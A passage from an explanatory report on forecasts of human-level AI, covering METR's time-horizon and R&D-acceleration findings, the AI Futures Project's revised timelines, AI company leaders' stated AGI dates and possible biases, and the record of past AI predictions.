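The largest problem is that METR's tasks differ from most jobs. They all involve software or research, and a computer can usually check the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are especially easy and cheap to check as it is on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, it seems to be only a third to a half as long as on METR's. A single date for when AI can do "a month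 of work" therefore leaves out large differences between kinds of work. If these ratios applied to a model with a 16-hour time horizon on METR's tasks, it could already do two months of easily checked programming, but only five to eight hours of a company's ordinary work.

### How the AI Futures model reaches broader AI

Even a perfect measurement of the time horizon would not show when a company could do without its programmers. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. The project therefore uses a computer model that estimates the date in several ways.

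The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. If a new method gets the same ability from half the computing power, it doubles effective compute. The model's inputs include trends in computing power and in the number of human researchers, and an estimate of how much AI already helps those researchers. The forecasters then choose how much effective compute an automated coder requires. They can derive this from the time horizon, from AI companies' revenue, or from coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at these companies work with AI than without it.

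The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives most weight to uplift, and first presents a simple version of the calculation. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1, which they assume doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo, the project's leader, estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

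Each of these numbers is a judgement. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the average reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, implying a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate, partly because employees may overestimate the benefit and partly out of deference to other researchers. A METR study of software developers found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because AI enthusiasts were less likely to take part. If the true figure in August was 1.2, the same calculation would give 33 months instead of 21, and a date in the spring of 2029.

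In the past, the leading company's revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the revenue method, forecasters extend this pattern and guess how much a company would earn when it had just built an automated coder. Revenue is a less direct measure of ability because a company can also raise it without a better model, for example by using more of its chips to serve customers.

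The model's next stage after coding is research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments and learning the right lessons from them. A company with an automated coder could still depend on people for this. As AI improves at both skills, it speeds up the research that produces the next AI, which speeds up research further. The forecasters call this feedback a takeoff. In August they slowed the takeoff in their model by including the time a company needs to retrain its AI models before it can benefit from a new algorithm.

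The model produces a probability distribution for each milestone, which each forecaster then adjusts by hand. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model, and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. His colleague Eli Lifland also moves his dates later to allow for mistakes nobody has found yet. With an earlier model, he moved a similar milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and he still thinks the later date was better.

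### What the companies measure

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish measurements of how much AI contributes to their own research. Anthropic rates its work on a six-level scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of the work under close direction. None of the categories Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

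Independent researchers proposed the scale, but Anthropic rates itself on it, using its own models. It also publishes only totals, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that a total can hide individual lines of research in which AI leads every task. The share also doesn't measure speed. If the quarter of tasks that Claude leads were already quick, the company saves little time.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself made the measurements behind this claim. People still direct the work and set priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

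By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. An agent that spends a day repeating a failed experiment adds as much to this number as one that spends the day making a discovery. OpenAI also publishes its agents' success rates for different kinds of research task, but not automation levels, so outsiders cannot compare its progress directly with Anthropic's.

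### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine its research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR studied training data, computing budgets, staff surveys and test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were between 1.3 and 3 times.

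Most of the public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that this faster growth did not come from Anthropic expanding its training compute faster. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the present speed-up to the use of AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

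Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make any later period look fast. The index may also exaggerate improvement on other work, because its tasks are easy to check.

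Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

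METR reached its conclusions independently. Zvi notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Because the result surprised METR's team, it is less likely to reflect their prior opinions, though they could still have misread the data.

### The forecast moves to 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week. In April, Kokotajlo's 50% date for an automated coder was mid-2028, and the project moved its dates only slightly earlier in August. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A company reaches this milestone, which is more advanced than the automated coder, when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's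 best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had previously put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at only 50%.

The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. As in August, the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

METR's report was the main reason for the change. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland and colleagues use this figure. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments,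 and writing code faster does not supply more of it.

They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Run the AI Futures model and keep only the simulations with a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
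| Extend the automation levels that Anthropic reports | late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that employees report | mid-2028 |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because they rely heavily on data from one company, much of which that company produced about itself. The February date also depends on the small fraction of simulations that matched METR's result, and the forecasters had considered those simulations very unlikely three months earlier. When a model gives an observed event such a low probability, its assumptions may need to change, and discarding the simulations that didn't match does not change them. Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also got later dates when they required the simulations to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May as well.

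They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. If a press article gives "mid-2028" for the automated coder, that is the project's forecast from before METR's report. The later forecast of "2027" depends on that report being roughly right.

### Is AI research really speeding itself up?

Sceptics doubt that the companies' impressive numbers show research is getting faster. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), written before METR's assessment, Ramez Naam pointed to OpenAI's results on real research tasks, which he read as flat. If AI were transforming research, he would expect improvement on those tasks as well as on benchmarks. Someone who looks only at released models can argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Zvi considers that argument reasonable for the public models,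 but thinks the results from Anthropic's unreleased models refute it.

A company's code output is poor evidence for either side. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to calculate researchers' speed-up from the growth in Anthropic's code output, using assumptions that some of his colleagues reject. The result depends on how easily extra code can substitute for the other things research needs. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half on other work, and each project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if AI made coding instant, she could finish at most twice as many projects. If her code output rises eightfold, she must be writing more code for each project, and the extra code may be worth much less than the code she would have written anyway.

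The same reasoning can reconcile two of METR's findings that seem to conflict. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's measured progress was only about twice as fast as before. If 48% of research time goes to steps that AI does not speed up, such as waiting for a training run, and the rest goes 12 times faster, the whole process takes 0.48 + 0.52/12 ≈ 0.52 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.9. A very large gain for individuals can therefore become a modest one for the company, though this does not show that the employees' estimate was right. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought.

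These slow steps are also why the speed-up could grow suddenly. In the same example, halving the unassisted part to 24% would raise the overall speed-up from 1.9 to 3.3. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that Claude's working sessions at Anthropic are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person to respond. Companies that want to move faster therefore have a strong reason to remove human approval. This would not remove every delay, because experiments still need chips and training runs still take time. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and is not confident.

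Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", so the company's judgement of its own speed has consequences. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold, though METR agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report, thinks Anthropic has passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic has only warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition, in a revised stock-market filing quoted in Zvi's *AI #193*. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and where it stands relative to the threshold.

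## What builders say, and why the goal looks near to them

The leaders of AI companies also give dates for human-level AI, but mostly in interviews and social media posts, with no published calculation for others to check. Many of the dates are close together, but they are for different achievements, ranging from AI that can do ordinary mental work to AI that exceeds all humans combined.

| Speaker | Date of remark | Estimate | What would arrive |
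|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2025 | 3 to 5 years (2028–2030) | AGI: every cognitive capability people have |
| | December 2025 | 5 to 10 years (2030–2035) | AGI |
| | May 2026 | About 2030 | AGI |
| | October 2026 | 2 to 3 years (2028–2029) | AGI |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | 50% chance by 2028 | "Minimal AGI": the cognitive tasks most people typically perform |
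| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | 2 to 3 years (2027–2028) | AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2025 | By 2030 | Models that do things people cannot do |
| | July 2026 | Very close | AGI |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | Already here, in his personal view | AGI |
| Elon Musk, xAI | July 2026 | About 5 years (2031) | AI that exceeds the sum of human intelligence |
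| | August 2026 | By the end of 2027 | AI that is superhuman at anything digital |

The years in brackets count from the date of each remark.

### Hassabis and Legg

Hassabis's estimate of the time to AGI grew longer during 2025 and then shorter in 2026, and by October it was roughly back where it had started. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, recorded him saying in January 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away. That December, he told Axios it was five to ten years away. Tom's Guide contrasts the December figure with the October estimate he gave to The Wall Street Journal's magazine, which makes his timeline appear to be shortening steadily. The Free Press Journal (2026) notes that the magazine gave his previous estimate as three to five years while other outlets cite longer ones, so his exact path is disputed.

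Hassabis's estimate of the time to AGI roughly doubled and then more than halved, while his definition of AGI stayed the same and his list of what AI still lacks hardly changed. In January 2025 he named reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses. A year later, in Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he named continual learning, better memory, and long-term reasoning and planning, and he repeated much the same list in April 2026. He may see partial progress on all of these problems, or he may expect researchers to solve them faster than he once did. Tom's Guide attributes part of his confidence to better agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps.

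Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has kept the same date for almost 15 years. In late 2011 he published a forecast on his blog of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. When he repeated the forecast in 2024, he defined AGI as AI with at least the same range of mental abilities as people, ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reports. He added that practical deployment was decades away, because AI would have to become cheaper and robotics would have to mature.

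Legg now uses a more exact name, "minimal AGI", for the 2028 milestone. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes the scale he set out in December 2025. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which he expected three to six years later, also covers exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies.

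Legg proposes a demanding test for even minimal AGI. An AI would first have to succeed at all typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system would then search for weak points, and it would pass only if they found none after months of trying. A model that proves new theorems but loses track of a long conversation would fail.

In December 2025 the two founders' dates were consistent. Hassabis's definition of AGI includes inventing scientific theories, so it matches Legg's full AGI. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, within the range Hassabis gave at the time. Hassabis has since moved to 2028 or 2029. Legg told the Financial Times in September 2026 that he was still comfortable with his forecast, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Both men now give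 dates around 2028 for AGI, but Legg's is for minimal AGI. Unless he has also brought full AGI forward, they disagree by two to six years about when it will arrive.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* includes a fuller quotation from The Verge, in which Brockman predicts that people looking back in a few years will date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Legg said it was premature to claim that anyone had achieved AGI.

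OpenAI did not make the claim formally. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares Brockman's remark with OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous and better than people at most economically valuable work. Astra is more autonomous than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. The evidence that Astra meets the charter's second requirement is weaker. It scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with several steps. These scores can't settle the question without human scores for comparison, but a model that fails more than half of the workflow tasks does not obviously outperform people at most valuable work.

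Altman's statements are less specific. In September 2025, he expected extraordinarily capable models by 2030 that could do things people cannot (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Calculators already do things people cannot, so this prediction depends heavily on what "extraordinarily capable" means. By July 2026, he considered AGI very close and GPT-5.6 near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

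Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the remark in the table at Davos in January 2025, and it no longer reflects his opinion. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks forecasters who have published more than one date for similar milestones, and finds that Amodei's forecast moved later between 2025 and 2026.

Musk gives different dates for different milestones. In July 2026 he told The Economist that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years, according to The Indian Express's *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years*. On 31 August he posted that by the end of 2027 AI would be superhuman at anything digital, which he defined as anything that doesn't require "shaping atoms". Three weeks later he was forecasting that AI would surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest,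 according to the headline of Jin (2026), *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*.

The longer of Musk's forecasts has moved from 2029 to 2031. In April 2024 he expected AI to exceed all humans in five years, according to Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, and he still expects it in five years.

### Whether language models are enough

Builders disagree about dates in large part because they disagree about method. Brockman thinks that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, will be enough. In April 2026 he said that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that they will reach AGI (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Hassabis is sure that large models will be a key component of AGI but suspects that researchers still need one or two big breakthroughs. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many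 years, considers language models a dead end for reaching AGI, a view Hassabis explicitly rejects.

If Brockman is right, extending the recent trend in language models is a reasonable way to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. If LeCun is right, those models can keep improving for years without bringing it closer, because someone has to develop a different kind of system first. Hassabis's position implies that the date depends partly on discoveries, which a company can't plan the way it plans next year's computing power. He still expects AGI within three years, so he must think that the missing ideas are close or that scaling may be enough without them.

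Continual learning shows what the dispute is about. Training sets the numbers inside a language model, and using the model does not normally change them. Suppose a newly hired accountant and a model both misread the same unusual contract, and a manager corrects them. The accountant remembers the correction, handles the next such contract properly, and over a year learns the firm's habits. The model may use the correction for the rest of the conversation, but it starts the next one without it unless somebody saves a note and supplies it again.

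Supporters of current methods can answer that good notes may be enough. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests an AI on unfamiliar games without instructions, give this view some support. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version, which removes the model's reasoning after each move, and 99.9% with a setup that kept that reasoning. The model was the same both times, so the extra software made up for much of what it lacked. But remembering the last move in a closed game is much easier than learning a job over a year, and ARC Prize, which runs the test, does not consider the result proof of AGI.

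The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts Hassabis's definition of AGI and preferred his January 2026 estimate of five to ten years to the shorter one that followed. Marcus expects no AGI this decade. He argues that AI models still make things up, which most people do only on purpose, and cannot match the best human writers. Hassabis also counts confident mistakes among the problems to solve, but expects them to be solved sooner than Marcus does. Marcus has twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars that Musk's forecasts are wrong, and says Musk did not reply.

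### Seeing the next model early

Builders can test a model months before outsiders can use it. If this early access makes human-level AI look near to them, their forecasts should change before other people's do, and outsiders who see the same evidence should move their forecasts closer to the builders'.

In April 2026 Brockman said OpenAI had "line of sight" to much better models that year, and the company released Astra five months later. Hassabis said in January 2026 that worries a year earlier about fading progress had puzzled people at Google DeepMind, because they had seen great improvements all along. The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates to 2027 after METR examined Anthropic's unreleased models and internal data.

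Builders also praise models that people outside the company cannot check. On 1 December 2026 Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). OpenAI and Amazon announced an expanded partnership at the same event, so he was speaking to potential customers.

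Other evidence fits badly with the idea that private knowledge is the main influence on builders' estimates. Hassabis's estimate grew longer in 2025, even though he says he kept seeing great improvements that year. FutureSearch finds that Amodei moved his date later over the same period as Metaculus users and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who depend mainly on public information. Between January and April 2026, everyone in its comparison who changed their date moved it earlier. If builders relied mainly on private knowledge, their estimates should sometimes move in a different direction from everyone else's.

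Early access probably also explains too little of the gap between builders' dates and the survey's. In the AI Impacts surveys, the 50% year moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two rounds. At that pace, a builder who sees each model five months before the public would give a date about two years earlier, but Hassabis's 2028 is 14 years earlier than the survey's 2042.

### Working where AI works best

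AI automates programming better than any other work, and AI companies are full of programmers. Anthropic reports that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software, and Google reports that AI writes 75% of its new code. People who see this every day might expect AI to automate other mental work soon. If so, programmers should predict earlier dates for human-level AI than colleagues in jobs where AI helps less, and their predicted dates should move earlier as AI gets better at code.

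Altman told an Amazon conference that at the start of 2026 people used models for some programming, but building entire applications with them was not yet mainstream. By December, he said, startups were doing in a weekend or an afternoon what would once have felt like years of work. He was describing digital work, and Musk's forecast for the end of 2027 also covers only digital work.

This experience may be a poor guide to other jobs. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing programs that exploit security flaws, but only 41.4% on the workflow test. A security engineer and an office manager could use the same model for a month and form very different impressions of how near AGI is. Even within AI research, people's impressions can far exceed the results, as Anthropic's employees' did when METR polled them about their own productivity.

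The share of code that AI writes also exaggerates how much of a programmer's job AI does. Suppose an engineer used to spend two days a week writing code and three days deciding what to build, talking to users and checking other people's work. AI now writes 80% of her code and saves her 80% of the writing time. That frees 1.6 days, about a third of her week. If she has to spend half a day checking the AI's code, she saves less than a quarter of her week. A company could therefore report that AI writes 80% of its code while still needing most of its programmers' time.

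Legg's forecast is a problem for this explanation too, because he made it long before AI could write useful software. Hassabis is another exception, because his estimate grew longer even though AI models became much better at METR's programming tasks during 2025. A company could test the explanation directly by asking its programmers and its lawyers when they expect human-level AI and comparing their answers.

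### Bets that paid off

Scaling means making AI better by training larger models with more computing power and data. Builders who have repeatedly relied on scaling and succeeded have some reason to expect it to work again. If they base their forecasts on this, the dates they predict for human-level AI should depend on how fast these inputs grow, and should move later when new models improve less than expected.

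Legg reasoned this way before AI had much success. In 2001 he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and accepted its claims that computing power and the amount of data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. IT之家 reports that he concluded from these claims and the technical trends of the time that AGI was possible within decades. In a later interview he said he thought there was already enough computing power, and that the first step would be to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He also said it would not surprise him if AGI had still not arrived by the end of the decade.

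Altman's confidence draws more on his own experience. In the July interview, he recalled that nearly all the cloud, chip and energy companies called OpenAI's plan crazy when it first asked them for enormous amounts of computing power. Microsoft was the first to agree. Even in early 2025, OpenAI worried that its revenue would not grow fast enough to pay for the computing power it was buying, so it expanded into consumer apps and media to make use of the chips. Altman now finds that worry absurd because the industry's revenue grew faster than expected. He also admitted that he might be too confident about OpenAI's progress and coming models.

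Past success with scaling does not show how much more of it the goal requires. In April 2024 Musk argued that AI hardware was growing at least tenfold every nine months, and guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. At that rate, hardware would have grown about 1,300-fold by August 2026, when he made a similar forecast for the end of 2027. Either the growth was slower than he thought or a thousandfold increase was not enough, and in both cases the hardware trend was little help in predicting the date.

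Scaling explains the changes in people's predicted dates better than private knowledge or programming does. FutureSearch describes forecasters moving their dates earlier after ChatGPT, later during a period it associates with xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini, and earlier again with Anthropic's rapid progress in 2026. One would expect this pattern from people who extrapolate from recent events. It is not a good sign for their accuracy because, as FutureSearch points out, a careful forecaster should not be able to predict which way her own estimate will move next. If she could, she should already have changed it.

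### Who takes the job

People who think human-level AI is a century away have little reason to join a company trying to build it. Legg saw this in AGI safety research, which people long declined to go into because they did not expect AGI for a hundred years. This selection can fill a company with people who expect AGI soon, even if nobody there has learned anything new.

Suppose 1,000 engineers could work at an AI company, and 100 of them expect AGI within five years. Half of those 100 take a job there, but only one in 20 of the other 900 does. The company then has 50 employees who expect AGI within five years and 45 who don't, so 53% of its staff expect it, compared with 10% of all 1,000 engineers. Those 50 might be right, but their majority isn't evidence that they are, because it comes from who chose to work there.

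Legg's career fits this pattern, since Kurzweil's argument persuaded him years before he helped found DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis said in January 2025 that he and his colleagues had been working on AGI for more than 20 years. 80,000 Hours considers company leaders an obviously selected group. Selection could also explain the divide that Field and colleagues found between academics and company researchers, but so could better information inside the companies.

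A single staff poll cannot separate these possibilities. A company would need to ask employees when they expect AGI, first when they are hired and again a year or two later. If selection is responsible, new employees should already give early dates. If what they see at work persuades them, their dates should move earlier after they join, and by more than those of similar people who took jobs elsewhere. METR's polls at Anthropic do not help because they covered productivity, not when AGI will arrive.

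Selection explains why builders give earlier dates than other researchers, but not why the same builder changes his estimate. Hassabis had wanted to build AGI for decades when he said it was five to ten years away, and ten months later he said two to three. Presumably something that happened in those ten months changed his mind.

### Money and standing

Company leaders can raise money, attract staff and win customers by convincing people that AGI is near. If this is the main reason they give early dates, they will probably do so more often around product launches and fundraising, and give later dates once they no longer benefit from early ones. They will probably also prefer definitions of AGI that their own products can meet.

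Brockman's announcement fits this. He made it at a product launch as a personal opinion, and OpenAI's launch materials did not repeat it, so the company got the attention without having to defend the claim. Hassabis has complained about AGI becoming a marketing term, but he also has commercial interests. He runs the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, which announced in May 2026 that it had raised $2.1 billion, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). That same month, he replaced his estimate of five to ten years with one of about 2030. However, he changed his estimate again in October, after giving up the day-to-day management of Google DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chairman. The timing of his estimates does not clearly support a financial motive.

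Forecasts from people who have left AI companies are a better test of whether short timelines are just promotion. NDTV reports that Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that superintelligence, AI that surpasses people across a broad range of mental tasks, could be a year to 18 months away. This is a more advanced milestone than Hassabis's AGI, yet Turner's date for it is earlier. He also puts the chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years at one in three, so he probably isn't trying to promote his former employer. Former employees can still have other incentives, such as shares they own or the attention that an alarming forecast brings.

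Leaders' calls for caution are weaker evidence that their talk of a near goal is about more than money. In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow the release of their most advanced models, which could cost Anthropic revenue. Altman told Fortune he would be willing to make a decision "extremely against" his investors' financial interest if safety required it, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. But a warning that a product may be too powerful also advertises its power, and a leader who promises to act against investors' interests gives up nothing until he has to keep the promise.

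The products a company gives up are better evidence than its public statements of whether it believes its own forecasts. By April 2026 OpenAI had dropped video generation to concentrate on its text models, and Brockman said it did not have enough computing power even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. A company that only wanted to sound close to AGI could have kept the video product and made the same speeches. But the decision also made commercial sense, because business customers pay for programming tools. It is therefore clearer evidence of confidence in text models than of belief in a particular date.

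Legg's forecast is the hardest to attribute to incentives. He published it when few people took AGI seriously, and he has not brought the date forward as the rewards for optimism have grown.

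## How earlier estimates turned out

Legg's forecast for 2028 can't be checked yet, but many older forecasts can. The best-known dates that AI researchers gave in the 1960s for human-level AI were far too early. Forecasts of AI's scores on particular tests a few years ahead have more often been too low.

### Dates that passed

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the most famous failed forecast, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980.

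Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate Simon's claim, because Simon also expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face service. But people can have a comparative advantage in work that machines can also do, as long as the machines are more useful elsewhere. Simon still predicted that machines would be able to do all human work, and in 1980 they could not. He did not predict HLMI, which also requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people.

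The other well-known example is less reliable. In a *Life* magazine article, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, and later said it was made up. Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained of imaginary quotations. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and thought the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

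Minsky's own writing is better evidence of what he believed than the magazine quotation. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A generation from 1967 ends in the 1990s, so this prediction was also too early.

In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his estimated wait had grown to 24 years.

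Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In 1972 Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would show adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% answered within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. Fifty years from the poll was 2022, so more than half of those polled gave dates that were too early, but the 42% did not.

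By 2006 opinion had become more pessimistic. Müller and Bostrom report votes from a conference at Dartmouth College marking the field's fiftieth anniversary. Of the 123 people who voted on when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 100 chose "more than 50 years" or "never", and only nine chose an answer within 25 years. If such machines arrive by 2031, the other 114 will have been too pessimistic.

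Muehlhauser found only one period, from 1956 to about 1973, when the AI field promised human-level machines, though people often describe it as making that promise again and again. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that did narrow commercial jobs such as configuring computer orders.

### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in a much larger collection of old forecasts. According to AI Impacts (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, had commissioned two researchers to gather the forecasts. The researchers searched the literature from the 1950s onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong and Sotala assigned each of these a single "median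 AI" year and compared the years.

Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test two popular sayings. They found no evidence that people predict AI will arrive just before their own death. They did find support for the saying that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, since that was the most common distance predicted by both experts and non-experts. The experts' dates also contradicted one another, and Armstrong and Sotala could not tell them apart from the non-experts' dates or from old predictions that had already failed.

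It is not surprising that expertise helped so little. A weather forecaster can learn from her mistakes because she finds out the next day whether she was right, but a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI in 20 years gets only one result, late in his career.

The collection is not a fair sample of what researchers believed, though. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. People who publish a date without being asked may also be more excited than their colleagues. In Michie's poll, by contrast, the most common answer was more than 50 years.

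Even a perfect sample of past forecasts would not show that today's forecasters are wrong. Suppose someone has said every year since 1960 that human-level AI is 20 years away, and it arrives in 2030. Her forecasts up to 2009 were too early, the one from 2010 was right, and the later ones were too late. A distance that never changes suggests that people were not learning from the evidence, but we can't tell from it how far away human-level AI is.

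Today's forecasts don't follow the old pattern either. Many builders now say two to five years, and the expected wait in the AI Impacts surveys has shrunk with every round. The record does show that people who knew the technology as well as anyone could be confident and wrong by decades. Their mistake may not have been obvious at the time. Muehlhauser guesses that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the main critic of the early optimists, would have convinced him, but is not sure. In a talk about the paper, Armstrong concluded that forecasters should widen their error bars, which allows for both later and earlier dates.

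### Tests that AI passed early

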